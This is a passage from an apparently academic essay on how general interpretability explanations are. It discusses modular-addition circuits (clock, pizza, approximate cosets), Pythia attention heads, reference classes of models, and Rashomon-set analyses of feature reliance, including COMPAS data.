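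To exclude this version, Woodward could also require a good explanation to cover all the circumstances in which the pigeon would peck or not peck. But suppose the pigeon would also have pecked if someone had offered it food, tickled its chin or electrically stimulated its cerebellum. The explanation with the fullest coverage is then that the target was red or someone did one of these other things. Buijsman calls this variable "something stimulating". Franklin-Hall points out that most outcomes have several possible causes, so the requirement would nearly always produce almost empty explanations.

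Blanchard (2020), in *Explanatory Abstraction and the Goldilocks Problem*, replies on Woodward's behalf that an explanation should identify changes that would have prevented the outcome. From "red" we learn that changing the target's colour alone would have prevented the peck. We don't learn this from "something stimulating", because that would also be true if someone had fed the pigeon. The colour would then have made no difference. Moving from "scarlet" to "red" loses no such information, because a target can't be two colours at once. If we turn it cyan, it is no longer red, whichever shade it was before.

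Blanchard turns this into a condition he calls specificity. Suppose a loose explanation cites X₁, which is true whenever at least one of X₂, X₃, …, Xₙ is true. If changing X₂ alone would have changed the outcome, and changing any of the others alone would not, then the explanation that cites X₂ is better, other things being equal.

Buijsman uses image classifiers to show that an explanation can be too narrow or too abstract. One classifier labelled a picture of a dragonfly on a yellow shovel "banana", but got the same picture right when the shovel was red or blue. "These particular pixels were yellow" is probably too narrow an explanation, since the classifier would presumably make the same mistake if the shovel were elsewhere in the picture. "The picture was mostly yellow" is more abstract, and can also be tested on a classifier that takes pictures of another size. At the other extreme,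 "the picture contained midsized objects" may correctly explain why a classifier answered "living room", but it would be more useful to know that the table led to that answer.

### "Mechanism A or mechanism B"

If one network does a task by mechanism A and another does it by mechanism B, the explanation "these networks use mechanism A or mechanism B" is true of both, so it has greater breadth than an explanation that cites only A. But it has the same fault as "something stimulating", because it does not specify which mechanism the first network uses. An engineer who wants to stop that network from doing the task needs to know that disabling A would work and disabling B would not. Like the law that combines falling bodies with gases, the explanation covers more cases by putting two explanations side by side.

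The sentence is also too easy to extend. If a third network uses mechanism C, we can add "or mechanism C". Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider it a virtue for an explanation to be "hard to vary", an idea they take from the physicist David Deutsch. They score an explanation by the logarithm of its accuracy minus its complexity, and call it hard to vary if no small edit would raise the score. An explanation that needs another clause for every new mechanism does badly by this standard.

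However, Blanchard means his condition only for explanations of single events. If someone asks why pigeons peck in general, he finds it perfectly appropriate to list all the causes. "How do networks do this task?" is also a general question, so "some use A and others use B" is a fair answer. Woodward would still use separate variables for colour, food and tickling, because they show that blindfolding the pigeon would disable the first cause but not the other two. A single variable would hide this. To predict which mechanism the next network will use, we also need a variable for whatever property of the model the choice between A and B depends on.

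### Adding on a circle

Interpretability researchers have met this problem in networks that do modular addition, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed number n, the modulus. On a clock, for example, n is 12, so five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. Researchers train a small network on pairs of numbers until it gives the right remainders, then try to work out its method. The method is not obvious in advance because the network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, with no sign that 5 comes after 4.

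*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) recounts how explanations of modular addition in these networks developed. Neel Nanda and colleagues concluded in 2023 that small transformers (transformers are the type of network behind most language models) place the numbers around a circle and add their angles. This explanation is the Fourier account, later nicknamed the "clock".

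With n = 12, each number k sits at an angle of 30k degrees. To add 9 and 5, the network combines 270° and 150° into 420°, which is the same direction as 60°, where 2 sits. The network stores each point as a pair of coordinates, the cosine and sine of its angle, so it can't simply add two angles. It needs products of coordinates:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.

Nanda and colleagues attributed this multiplication to the transformer's attention mechanism.

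A trained network uses several circles at once. On a circle of frequency f, each number sits at f times its usual angle, so numbers that are neighbours on one circle may be far apart on another. The network gives each possible answer c a score that is roughly the sum, over its frequencies, of

cos(2πf(a + b − c)/n).

The right answer scores the maximum of 1 on every circle. One circle is enough in principle, but with n = 59 and f = 1, an answer that is off by one scores 0.994. Adding other frequencies widens the gap between the right answer and the wrong ones. Nanda and colleagues found between three and eight frequencies in their networks.

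Ziqian Zhong and colleagues, also in 2023, described a rival circuit called the "pizza". It averages the two points instead of adding their angles, which requires no multiplication. The midpoint between 9 and 5 on the clock face lies in the direction of 210°, halfway between 270° and 150°. Doubling that angle gives 420° again, which corresponds to 2. But the midpoint moves towards the centre as the two numbers get further apart. For 9 and 5 it lies half a radius from the centre. For 10 and 4, which also add up to 2, it is at the centre and has no direction. With an odd modulus such as 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite each other, but some pairs come close and give a weak signal. The network then has to rely on other frequencies, at which the same two numbers lie closer together.

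Zhong and colleagues used a setting that varied the transformer's attention from uniform, where every input gets the same weight, to fully learnable. They associated the pizza with uniform attention and the clock with learnable attention. They also found both circuits inside a single network, so this setting does not fully supply the further variable that "clock or pizza" needs, and disabling one circuit would not necessarily stop the network from adding. Blanchard's condition applies directly because the clock and the pizza, unlike two colours of one target, are not mutually exclusive.

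One could avoid the dispute by claiming only that these networks place numbers on circles. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) cites seven studies in support of this and finds circles in both the representations of the input numbers and the weights for the possible answers. The claim is informative because under neural collapse, a general theory of trained classifiers, a network with 59 possible answers should spread them over 58 dimensions, whereas a circle needs only two. But the claim covers both the clock and the pizza only because it leaves out how the network adds the numbers, which happens between the input representations and the answer weights.

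### One algorithm for the clock and the pizza

McCracken and colleagues look for an explanation that covers both circuits and still describes how the network gets from the inputs to the answer. They start from the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which lets us break a calculation with a large modulus into several with smaller ones. For example, 91 is 7 × 13. Suppose we know that a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, and 10 when divided by 13. The first fact restricts it to 3, 10, 17 and so on, and the second to 10, 23, 36 and so on. Only 10 is in both lists. Mathematicians call a list of numbers with the same remainder a coset.

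The team first expected networks to use exact cosets whenever n had suitable factors. For example, when n = 66, a neuron with frequency 11 would use exact cosets, because its circle has only six distinct points, with eleven numbers at each. The networks did favour frequencies that divide n, but they often learned only one of them, alongside others that do not. Both kinds of neuron seemed to work in the same way. When n = 67, which is prime, every number has its own point on the circle, so there are no useful cosets.

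McCracken and colleagues replaced the coset with an "approximate coset", a run of numbers that are neighbours on the circle for a given frequency. In their account, each neuron responds when the answer lies in a certain run. Neurons of different frequencies respond to different runs, and the model outputs the answer that best matches their combined responses. They argue that the clock and the pizza are two ways of carrying out this one abstract algorithm. They compare this to breadth-first search, a standard procedure for exploring a network of points, which a programmer can write with different data structures.

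This account meets the requirements for reuse fairly well. Its variables are frequencies and phases (how far a wave is shifted along the circle), which exist in every network McCracken and colleagues trained, including transformers and simpler networks without attention, with one to four layers. The account also includes a condition on how many frequencies a network learns. Networks with a single hidden layer and fixed input codes learn about n/2 frequencies (29 for n = 59). Networks that have more layers, or that can learn their own representation of the input numbers, use far fewer. McCracken and colleagues found this condition but don't know why it matters.

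For networks that meet it, the account predicts that the number of frequencies should grow only with the logarithm of n. If a network has m frequencies chosen at random, then the right answer beats every other by at least δm, with probability ρ or more, provided that

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1).

Since m is also the right answer's score, δ is its lead as a share of that score. Five frequencies are enough for a 90% chance of a lead of one tenth when n = 59, and nine are enough when n = 5,900. When the team trained networks with moduli of very different sizes, the number of frequencies closely followed a logarithmic curve. The logarithmic growth was a prediction about networks that nobody had yet examined, although the theorem shows only how many frequencies would be enough, not how many a network will learn.

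Their other main test reused only the form. They fitted a wave to each neuron, with its own frequency and phases, and replaced the neurons with these waves. In most cases the network still answered correctly. A few numbers per neuron had to account for its response to all n² pairs of inputs (3,481 when n = 59), so the form rules out many possible responses. But in deeper transformers, the later layers also contained waves in a + b, and the team had to add these to the form to keep the accuracy.

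The wider account omits the step that distinguished the clock from the pizza, so it doesn't specify whether a network multiplies coordinates or averages points. It also doesn't specify how many neurons respond to each frequency. Its definition of an approximate coset is very loose, because a run of neighbours may have any length. Any neuron whose response is a single wave will be active on some run of neighbours, so most of the evidence for approximate cosets is really evidence for waves. The claims that could easily have been false are that the neurons respond in waves and that so few frequencies are enough.

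It is still better than "clock or pizza", for a reason Blanchard discusses using the bridges of Königsberg. Nobody can cross every bridge in a town exactly once and return to the start if any of its land masses has an odd number of bridges. Like "clock or pizza", this condition can be read as a list of alternatives, since it is met if the first land mass has an odd number, or the second, and so on. But a theorem connects these alternatives, and we need the theorem to understand the case. Blanchard would therefore keep the general statement and add which land masses have an odd number of bridges. An explanation of a particular network could similarly combine the abstract algorithm with a description of how that network carries it out.

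Seven months later, members of the same team proposed a different solution. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argue that the clock, as Zhong and colleagues described it, does not arise in practice. They consider the total input to a neuron in the first layer after attention, which is approximately

cos(θₐ + φ) + cos(θ_b + ψ),

where θₐ and θ_b are the angles of the two numbers and φ and ψ are the neuron's phases. If φ equals ψ in every neuron of a given frequency, two coordinates are enough to describe what all these neurons receive, and they are the coordinates of the pizza's midpoint, apart from a factor of two. The possible values then fill a disc. If the phases are independent of each other, the description takes four coordinates, two for each number, and the values form a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut.

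They then trained hundreds of networks. They found the disc in networks that add the representations of the two numbers before the first layer, and the torus in networks that receive them side by side. Transformers with learnable attention, which were supposed to be clocks, also had the disc. So did a trained clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published, in which two coordinates accounted for more than 99% of the variation.

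This explanation covers more networks without the earlier loss of detail. It includes a variable, whether the two phases match, that determines which arrangement a network has, and the network's design largely determines its value. It also shows how the two arrangements are related, because adding the torus's coordinates in pairs produces the disc. The explanation therefore covers both circuits in the way that Newton's version of the law of falling bodies covers two planets.

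But the evidence comes from one task and from overlapping teams, and the theorem covers only the first layer. Later layers of deep transformers do contain waves in a + b, the quantity that a clock computes, and every network that solves the task must compute something like them by the end. The disagreement with Zhong and colleagues is therefore about where the network combines the angles. Another way of training might still produce a true clock.

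### From numbers to shuffles

A second set of studies tried to extend the clock account to other tasks. Addition on a clock face is an example of a mathematical group, a collection of operations that can be combined and undone. Shuffles of a list form another group, because one shuffle followed by another is also a shuffle. In 2023, Bilal Chughtai and colleagues proposed that networks solve all such tasks the same way, by representing each element of the group as a matrix and multiplying the matrices. A matrix is a table of numbers that here stands for an operation such as a rotation. For clock arithmetic the matrices are rotations of the circle, so the clock account is a special case of this proposal.

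This greatly widened the explanation's coverage in one step, and the explanation was easy to carry over because suitable matrices exist for every finite group. But a network trained on a task may not use a mathematical description that exists for it. Dashiell Stander and colleagues trained networks on shuffles under the same conditions and found that the networks relied on cosets instead of matrices. For example, the shuffles that move the first item to third place form one coset. If another shuffle then moves the third item to fifth place, the two together move the first item to fifth place. Enough facts of this sort identify the combined shuffle without multiplying matrices.

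McCracken and colleagues think this refutes Chughtai and colleagues' general claim. Ayonrinde and Jaburi report a more awkward finding by Wilson Wu and colleagues (2024), that the two teams' apparently valid explanations of the same model contradicted each other. If so, at least one explanation was wrong or incomplete about the network it was meant to explain, and extending it to more models could not have fixed that.

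Wu and colleagues tried to unify the two accounts. To verify the resulting explanation, they used it to prove that a network must reach at least a certain accuracy, without trying every input. If an explanation is wrong about how the network works, or leaves out too much, such a proof guarantees little or nothing. When only the form of the explanation is reused, the proof still has to use each network's own parameters.

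Stander and colleagues' coset explanation is hard to apply to addition. A prime modulus has no useful cosets, so the explanation's main variable doesn't exist in a network that adds modulo 59. Approximate cosets solve this problem, because exact cosets are a special case of them, and McCracken and colleagues conjecture that networks trained on any group will use one or the other. For shuffles, the broader term adds nothing to what Stander and colleagues found, and it loses the information that the cosets are exact. The conjecture will be more useful if it holds for other groups. McCracken and colleagues ran no experiments on shuffles, and they leave the many groups between clock arithmetic and shuffles to future work.

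### Five ways in which components can correspond

These disputes were partly about what would count as the same circuit. Two networks may both represent numbers as points on circles but use different frequencies, or learn the same arrangement in different layers. Trott distinguishes five ways in which components of two models can correspond, and suggests that researchers who make a claim about several models should specify which they mean. His examples concern attention heads, but he intends the scheme for any component.

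| Correspondence | What the components share | Sample claim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Function | What they do | Every model studied has heads that perform function X. |
| Position | Where they sit, by layer number or by relative depth | Heads that perform X sit halfway through the layers of every model. |
| Development | When they appear in training | Heads that perform X appear once a model has read 2 billion tokens (words or parts of words). |
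| Relation | How they connect to other components | Heads that perform X sit in the layer just after heads that perform Y. |
| Configuration | Their geometric arrangement | Heads that perform X have weights in the same region of the space of possible weights. |

According to Trott, induction heads correspond across models in four of these respects. Heads with this function exist in models of various sizes, emerge in a similar way during training, and tend to sit at similar relative depths. By definition, they work together with another head that attends to the previous word. Other components correspond in fewer respects. In Trott's experiment on the Pythia models, heads that attend to the previous word appeared at about the same time in training but in different places.

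The modular addition studies mostly make claims about how representations are arranged, such as in a circle, a disc or a torus. *Beyond Neural Collapse* adds a claim about how the arrangement develops during training. In the studies it reviews, the circle in the last layer usually becomes visible before the representations of the inputs have settled. This order could hold across networks that share no frequency, and a researcher who compared only fully trained networks would miss it.

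Trott treats a shared function as the minimum. All the other sample claims are about "heads that perform X", so we can't test them until we have found those heads in each model by what they do. A shared position means little without a shared function, since two heads halfway through their models may have nothing else in common. Heads that do the same job can still be in different layers or develop at different times, which Trott compares to different organisms often evolving the same ability in different ways. He doesn't require the other correspondences, but thinks that each one we find should make us more confident that the two circuits are alike.

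How much we learn from finding a shared function depends on how we describe the function. "Adds numbers modulo 59" is too general, because it fits every network that has learned the task, whatever its method. "Responds to multiples of frequency 17" is too specific, since two networks with the same method usually learn different frequencies. A description such as "responds in a wave to each of the two numbers, with matching phases" is more useful, because a researcher can look for it in a network with any frequencies, and it is false of the networks that form a torus.

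## Choosing the models that the claim is about

The account of breadth behind the tench example counts only relevant models but leaves open which ones are relevant. An explanation could hold for nearly all convolutional networks but hardly any other models, so saying that it covers many models means little without naming the group. A reference class is the set of models a researcher intends a general claim to cover.

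Trott defines a model instance by its architecture, initial parameters and training data. We can then describe a reference class by stating which of these may vary, and by how much. This is better than a list of model names because we can tell whether a model released later belongs to the class.

Researchers have to describe the models that a claim is about before they see the results. Otherwise, they could dismiss every model that contradicts the explanation as irrelevant, and the explanation would then cover all the remaining models. For example, "language models with induction heads contain induction heads" is true of every model it is about, but only because it excludes models without induction heads.

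### From one design to many

The narrowest useful class of models contains one design trained on one dataset with different random seeds, the numbers that determine the random choices in training, including the starting parameters. An explanation that holds for one seed but fails for the others describes something that happened by chance in one training run. If it holds for all of them, the design and the data usually lead to the same result.

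Seeds are also the one part of a model that researchers can easily sample at random, because a computer can generate as many as they have the compute to train. If nine out of nine random seeds show a mechanism, we can be 95% confident that at least 72% of all seeds would. If the true share were 72%, nine successes in a row would happen only about one time in twenty. But this figure applies only to models with that design, trained on that dataset.

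A somewhat wider class contains several sizes of model from one family. Larger models have more layers and heads, but the data and most of the training recipe stay the same. An explanation that holds at 14 million and 410 million parameters probably holds at 160 million too. Applying it to a model with hundreds of billions of parameters is much riskier, especially if the results already change with size. If they do, the explanation should include size as a variable.

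Models from different families differ in many ways at once, including their training text, tokenization and training schedule. If an explanation holds across several families, that suggests none of these differences matters much, at least within the range the chosen models cover. A failure is hard to interpret because any of the differences could be responsible, so comparing families is a poor way to find out what an explanation depends on, though a good way to show that it applies widely.

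The widest classes of models include different architectures. If an explanation holds for all of them, the cause is probably in the task or the data rather than the architecture. For example, networks that do modular addition show wave-like responses whether or not they have attention. But many explanations can't be this general. A claim about attention heads, for instance, doesn't apply to a network without them.

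A claim about a wide class of models still needs narrow tests, such as comparing training runs of the same model that differ only in seed. Suppose someone finds the same kind of attention head in different layers of a small model and a large one. Two seeds of the small model might differ just as much, so this comparison alone doesn't show that size determines the layer.

### When and where previous-word heads form

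Trott's experiment with the Pythia models shows that this can happen. Pythia is a family of English language models with published checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. Trott examined 36 models, nine seeds at each of four sizes (14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters), at 16 checkpoints each. He looked for "1-back heads", which attend to the token just before the current one. This is simple and useful for a language model to do, so he expected even small models to learn it.

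He ran the models on sentences from ten English stories of about 1,000 words each. When a head processes a token, it divides its attention among that token and the earlier ones, in shares that add up to 1. For a sentence of n tokens, the head's score is

R = [A(2, 1) + A(3, 2) + … + A(n, n − 1)] / (n − 1),

where A(i, j) is the share that token j receives when the head processes token i. In a sentence of four tokens, a head that gives the previous token shares of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 scores 0.8. Trott averaged each head's score over the sentences, then followed the highest score in each model over the course of training.

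In all four sizes, this score began to rise sharply at around 1,000 training steps, when the models had been trained on about 2 billion of their 300 billion tokens. A single curve based only on the training step accounted for 95% of the variation in the highest scores of all the models. On average, trajectories correlated at 0.99 between two seeds of the same size and at 0.95 between two models of different sizes. In larger models, the score started to rise slightly earlier, rose more steeply and reached a higher peak.

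The correlations are a little less impressive than they look. A correlation doesn't depend on how high a curve rises, so any two scores that start low and climb at about the same time will correlate strongly. Most of the checkpoints came from the first 1,000 of 143,000 steps, and the last three were more than 40,000 steps apart, so Trott could have missed later differences in timing. Larger models may peak higher partly because they have more heads, and the best of many heads tends to score higher than the best of a few.

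The layer where the heads formed varied much more across models than the time when they formed. In the smallest models, the heads tended to form in layer 3 or layer 4, depending on the seed. Across sizes, there was some sign of a peak in the middle layers but little consistency otherwise. A study of a single seed could have reported both the time and the layer correctly, but only the time would have held for the other models. Two models can therefore belong to the same reference class for one claim and not for another.

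Trott measured only where the heads attend, not whether they affect the model's predictions. A head could attend to the previous token without having any such effect, and he regards the attention pattern as necessary but not sufficient for calling something a 1-back head. He deliberately chose an easy case, reasoning that if findings did not carry over between seeds and sizes of one design, they would be unlikely to carry over in harder cases. The experiment supports a claim about when this attention pattern appears in Pythia models of up to 410 million parameters, all trained on the same data.

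### Why twenty models may count for two

Few developers publish several versions of a model trained from different random seeds, so researchers mostly test explanations on whatever models they can download. These are not a random sample of possible models. Trott compares the problem to one in cognitive science, which has long relied too heavily on English speakers from Western, industrialised countries. Developers also tend to copy designs that have worked and abandon those that haven't. A mechanism that appears in every released model may therefore be a product of their common recipe, and testing more models made by that recipe would not reveal this.

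Released models are not independent. Many of them learned from overlapping collections of web text. Some developers use distillation, training a small model to imitate the outputs of a larger one. Others train a finished model a little further for a special purpose, so a dozen models with different names may all come from the same original. If a mechanism formed in that original, the dozen may have inherited it, in which case finding it in all of them is not much better evidence of generality than finding it in one.

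Survey statisticians have a formula for this. Suppose we want to estimate what share of models have a certain mechanism, and the results for any two of our n models have a correlation of r. Then our models give us only as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1) r)

independent ones. If r is 0.5, twenty models are worth 1.9 independent models, and a hundred are worth 1.98. However many we add, we never get past two. Researchers seldom know r, but they can often find out which models share an ancestor, and count those as one. (Near-copies cause trouble for average scores as well.)

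Common ancestry is not a problem if the claim is only about the ancestor's descendants. Finding the mechanism in all twelve is good evidence that further training does not remove it. For a wider claim, as Hancox-Li notes, agreement shows that the differences between the models don't matter. But if twenty companies train on much the same web text, agreement between their models can't show whether that text is responsible for the mechanism. Training one small model on different text would help more than downloading ten more models.

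### All the models that predict well

A reference class can also include models that nobody has trained. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, study the set of all models that predict well enough, which they call a Rashomon set. Statisticians use the term "Rashomon effect" when many different models fit the same data about equally well. The name comes from Kurosawa's film *Rashomon* (1950), in which four witnesses describe the same encounter differently.

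To define the set, we need a class F of candidate models, such as all linear formulas that use certain features. We also need a loss L, which measures how wrong a prediction is, and a reference model to compare the candidates with. This could be a flowchart that an emergency room already uses to predict how severe an injury is. The Rashomon set is then

R(ε) = { f in F : E[L(f)] ≤ E[L(f_ref)] + ε },

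where E is the average over the population, f_ref is the reference model and ε is the extra loss that we are willing to tolerate. Different analysts might have arrived at different members of this set by cleaning the data differently or choosing other features. The set is often infinite, but for some classes we can calculate what is true of all its members, so we don't have to rely on a sample.

Fisher and colleagues use such sets to find out how much good models depend on a feature. They start with a single model and shuffle the feature's values, so that each person in the data gets, say, somebody else's age. The model reliance is

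MR(f) = (loss after shuffling) / (loss before shuffling).

A value of 1 means the model doesn't rely on the feature, and a value of 2 means its loss doubles without it. One can also subtract the losses instead of dividing them, in which case 0 means no reliance.

Model class reliance is the range from the lowest to the highest model reliance in the Rashomon set. If even the lowest value is well above 1, every good model in the class needs the feature. If even the highest value is close to 1, none of them relies on it much. If the range is wide, there is no general answer to how much good models rely on the feature.

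The range can be wide even in a very simple case. Suppose a dataset contains the same quantity twice, in columns x₁ and x₂, and the outcome we want to predict is equal to that quantity. Consider the models that predict

w x₁ + (1 − w) x₂,

with w anywhere from 0 to 1. All of them predict perfectly, so they all belong to the Rashomon set even if ε is zero. Now shuffle x₁. A case with the true value x gets some other case's value x′, which makes the prediction wrong by w(x′ − x). On average, (x′ − x)² is twice the variance of x, so the mean squared error rises from zero to

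2w² Var(x).

We have to use the difference here because the ratio would require dividing by zero. The reliance on x₁ is zero for w = 0, half the variance for w = ½, and twice the variance for w = 1. An explanation that refers to x₁ may be correct about one of these models and wrong about another that makes the same predictions.

We can fix this by changing the explanation. If we shuffle both columns together, the error rises by 2 Var(x) whatever w is. The explanation "the model relies on this quantity, from whichever column" is therefore true of every model in the set, to exactly the same degree. Fisher and colleagues also define a conditional version of reliance, in which we shuffle x₁ only among cases that have the same x₂. In this example, that shuffle would change nothing because those cases also have the same x₁, so none of the models relies on information that only x₁ contains. Fisher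 and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts promotions from age and wealth, where we may want to know how much the model relies on information that only wealth contains.

Fisher and colleagues stress that model class reliance doesn't depend on the training method. This makes it general, but the range therefore doesn't show which models training will produce. Suppose we train a model on the two identical columns by gradient descent, the usual method, which repeatedly adjusts each weight to reduce the error. Since the columns are identical, each step changes both weights by the same amount. If both start near zero, both end up near ½. "Trained models rely about equally on both columns" would then be true for every random seed, although the Rashomon set also contains models that ignore one column.

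The tench classifier may be a similar case. If fingers and fish nearly always appear together in the photographs, a classifier could presumably do well by using either. A Rashomon set could show that high accuracy does not require relying on fingers. To show that trained networks rely on them anyway, researchers have to train networks and check whether they do.

### Race and criminal history

Rashomon sets are useful when the model is secret. COMPAS, a program that courts use to predict reoffending, belongs to a private company. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS's scores, found that this model depended on race, and concluded that the program depends on race or on something that stands in for it. Dong and Rudin (2020) object in *Variable Importance Clouds* that another model might reproduce the scores just as well without using race.

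Fisher and colleagues used records of 3,373 defendants from Broward County, Florida, to study a flexible class of models that predict a defendant's COMPAS score for violent reoffending. They set ε at 10% of the loss they had estimated for this class. Within the resulting set, reliance on race and sex together ranged from 1.00 to 1.56. Reliance on age, the number of prior offences and whether the current charge was a felony ranged from 1.77 to 3.61. A model can therefore imitate COMPAS well without relying on race and sex, but it has to rely to some extent on the other three variables.

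To draw a conclusion about COMPAS itself, Fisher and colleagues had to assume that their class contains a good imitation that relies on these features as much as COMPAS does. Under this assumption, and allowing for sampling error, the upper limit for race and sex is 1.73, so they conclude that race and sex play at most a modest role. That would not make the scores fair because, as they point out, a person's criminal record may itself reflect biased policing.

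Dong and Rudin studied how models' reliance on one feature relates to their reliance on another. They recorded how much each model in a Rashomon set relied on every feature, so each model is a point and the set is a cloud of points. Using records of 7,214 defendants from the same county, they predicted who would reoffend within two years from six yes-or-no features. For logistic regression, a standard formula for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, reliance on race reached about 1.05 and reliance on criminal history about 1.13. Reliance on criminal history was only between 1.025 and 1.075 among the models that relied most on race, and reliance on race was below its maximum among those that relied most on criminal history.

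Hancox-Li cites this trade-off, which appears at the edge of the set, where all the models are equally accurate. Dong and Rudin describe the slope as slight, and all these numbers are small (a reliance of 1.05 means that shuffling the feature raises the loss by 5%). But they found the same pattern in decision trees, a very different kind of model. They found no such trade-off between criminal history and age in the logistic models.

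Dong and Rudin showed that models can predict reoffending about as well without race, but COMPAS might still use it. Their result therefore does not quite address ProPublica's analysis, which modeled COMPAS scores. Fisher and colleagues also modeled the scores, so their analysis is more relevant to whether COMPAS uses race.

Dong and Rudin got clearer results from other data, a survey about whether drivers would accept a coupon for a coffee shop. Every good logistic model of these data relied on whether a person never drinks coffee, with reliance ranging from 1.19 to 1.31. Reliance on sunny weather was always 1.00, which means that none of the good models needed that variable. Dong and Rudin could make these claims about the whole class of models without assuming that any particular model was typical.

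### Listing every good model

Dong and Rudin explored the logistic models by sampling randomly from the set. For some simple classes, researchers can now list every good model instead and check an explanation against each one. *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (Donnelly, Rudin and colleagues, 2023) reports that software for making such lists had recently become available for sparse decision trees, which are trees with few branches.

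But the list depends heavily on the data. Donnelly and colleagues resampled a simulated dataset of 124 observations 500 times, each time drawing observations at random so that some appeared more than once and others not at all. The number of good trees ranged from ten to more than ten thousand. Their reliance on one feature (measured as a difference) ranged from −0.1 to 0.33 in one resample and from 0.33 to 0.36 in another. A researcher with the first resample would have concluded that good models can do without the feature, while one with the second would have concluded that they all need it.

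Donnelly and colleagues therefore average over the resamples. For each feature j and each level of reliance k, their Rashomon Importance Distribution is

RID_j(k) = average over resamples of (good models whose reliance on j is at most k) / (all good models).

Suppose one resample has ten good trees, four of which have a reliance of at most 0.2, and another has 10,000 good trees, 9,000 of which do. The distribution at 0.2 is the average of 40% and 90%, or 65%. Pooling all the trees would have given about 90%, because almost all of them come from the second resample. In simulations, this method ranked features correctly in complex cases where other methods failed. Donnelly and colleagues also used it to look for genes that help predict the amount of HIV in infected people, and found one, LINC00486, that nobody had studied in connection with HIV.

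The distribution still counts every tree in a set equally. If hundreds of slightly different trees predict in one way and a single tree predicts in another, the first way gets hundreds of times the weight of the second. Near-copies are therefore a problem here too, even though no tree is derived from another.

*From Sequential Nodes to GPU Batches* (Liu and Lodi, 2026) extends complete listing to sparse generalised linear models, which include linear and logistic regression with a limited number of features. The program repeatedly splits the problem into two branches, one that includes a given feature and one that excludes it. For each branch, it calculates a lower bound on the loss of any model in that branch. When searching for the best model, it can discard a branch as soon as the bound reaches the lowest loss found so far. When searching for the Rashomon set, it discards a branch only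 if the bound is more than 1 + ε times the lowest loss. Branches can number in the millions, and processing many of them at once on GPUs made the search for the best model ten to a hundred times faster on hard problems.

Liu and Lodi list sets of features, each with only its best weights. In the example with two identical columns, this would reduce the infinitely many perfect models to at most three entries: the first column, the second column, and both. This keeps the list finite and removes many near-copies, but it hides how reliance varies among models that use the same features. If ε is large, even this list gets too long, so they keep only a fixed number of the best entries.

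Methods based on Rashomon sets are still far from practical for large neural networks. In 2018, Fisher and colleagues called calculating model class reliance for neural networks an open problem. Dong and Rudin avoided the problem by leaving the image network VGG16 unchanged and varying only the final step, a logistic regression that used 61 of the network's features to tell cats from dogs. For each of four resulting models, they altered a picture to make the model more confident that it showed a dog. The changes were similar overall but differed in detail. For two models, the altered picture gained something like a dog's head above the animal, and for the other two it gained an eye. Liu and Lodi cite a 2025 study that applied Rashomon sets to prototypical-part networks, which classify an image by comparing parts of it with learned examples. For a language model with billions of parameters,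 the realistic option is to compare models across seeds, sizes and families.

### What the tolerance and the model class decide

There is no correct value of ε, and the choice can determine the answer. Suppose we have the two identical columns again, measure the quantity from its average, and let the two weights add up to b instead of 1. The loss is then (1 − b)² Var(x), and the reliance on both columns together is 2b Var(x). If we tolerate an extra loss of 1% of the variance, b can be anywhere from 0.9 to 1.1, and the reliance is between 1.8 and 2.2 times the variance, so every good model needs the columns. If we tolerate an extra loss equal to the whole variance, b can be zero, and the set includes a model that ignores both columns and always predicts the average. This useless model would count as good, so we would have to say that good models don't need the columns.

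Researchers also apply the tolerance ε in different ways, so a reader needs to know which rule they used before comparing two values of ε. Fisher and colleagues add ε to the reference model's loss, whereas Dong and Rudin multiply the loss by 1 + ε. If the reference model has zero loss, multiplying leaves the limit at zero, so Dong and Rudin's rule admits only other models with zero loss.

The choice of model class can matter even more. In the example, w ran from 0 to 1, but 3x₁ − 2x₂ also predicts perfectly, and its reliance on x₁ is 18 times the variance. Without a limit on w, reliance has no upper limit. In real data, Dong and Rudin found that age was more important than gender among logistic models but less important among decision trees. "Gender matters less than age for predicting reoffending" is therefore a claim about logistic models, although its wording doesn't mention them.

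If the class is too simple, the range may also miss the real-world relationship the models are meant to capture. Fisher and colleagues simulated data in which the true relationship was curved to varying degrees, and used straight-line models to estimate how much it relied on each feature. Their intervals were reliable when the curve was moderate but missed the true value too often when it was strong. Larger samples generally made this worse, because the intervals narrowed around a wrong value.

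The definition of a Rashomon set also includes the data used to measure the loss. On photographs of tench held by anglers, a classifier that relies on fingers and one that relies on the fish may do equally well and belong to the same Rashomon set. Only the second would do well on photographs of tench under water. Anyone studying how good classifiers recognise a tench therefore has to decide which photographs the classifiers should do well on before asking what they have in common.

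## Scoring an explanation on models it was not built from

Once researchers have settled on a set of models and inputs, they can measure how well an explanation fits them. Buijsman suggests using the mean squared error. For every model b and every input X, we take the difference between the output that the rule predicts and the output that the model gives, square it, and average the results:

error(G) = [sum over all b and X of (G(b, X) − b(X))²] / (number of models × number of inputs).

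If a classifier gives a photograph a 0.9 probability of showing a tench and the rule predicts 0.7, that photograph adds 0.04 to the sum. Squaring makes large errors count for more, so one error of 0.4 adds as much as four errors of 0.2.

Buijsman expects "quite a few practical issues" in doing this across algorithms, but doesn't describe them. One is that the formula uses the same X for every model, even though models take inputs in different formats. Image classifiers take pictures of different sizes, and one hiring model may take a whole résumé while another takes a form with ten boxes. Researchers therefore have to treat X as a photograph or an applicant and convert it into whatever each model accepts. The conversion can distort the results. If shrinking a photograph blurs the fingers, a rule about fingers will seem wrong for the model that received the small version.

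Differences in output scale cause a similar problem. Suppose one model gives a probability from 0 to 1 and another gives a score from 0 to 100. An error of a tenth of the scale adds a squared error of 0.01 for the first model and 100 for the second, so the average depends almost entirely on the second model. Dividing each model's squared error by the variance of its outputs fixes this. A rule that always predicts a model's average output then scores exactly 1, which is a useful baseline. But if a model's outputs hardly vary, even tiny errors will produce a large score.

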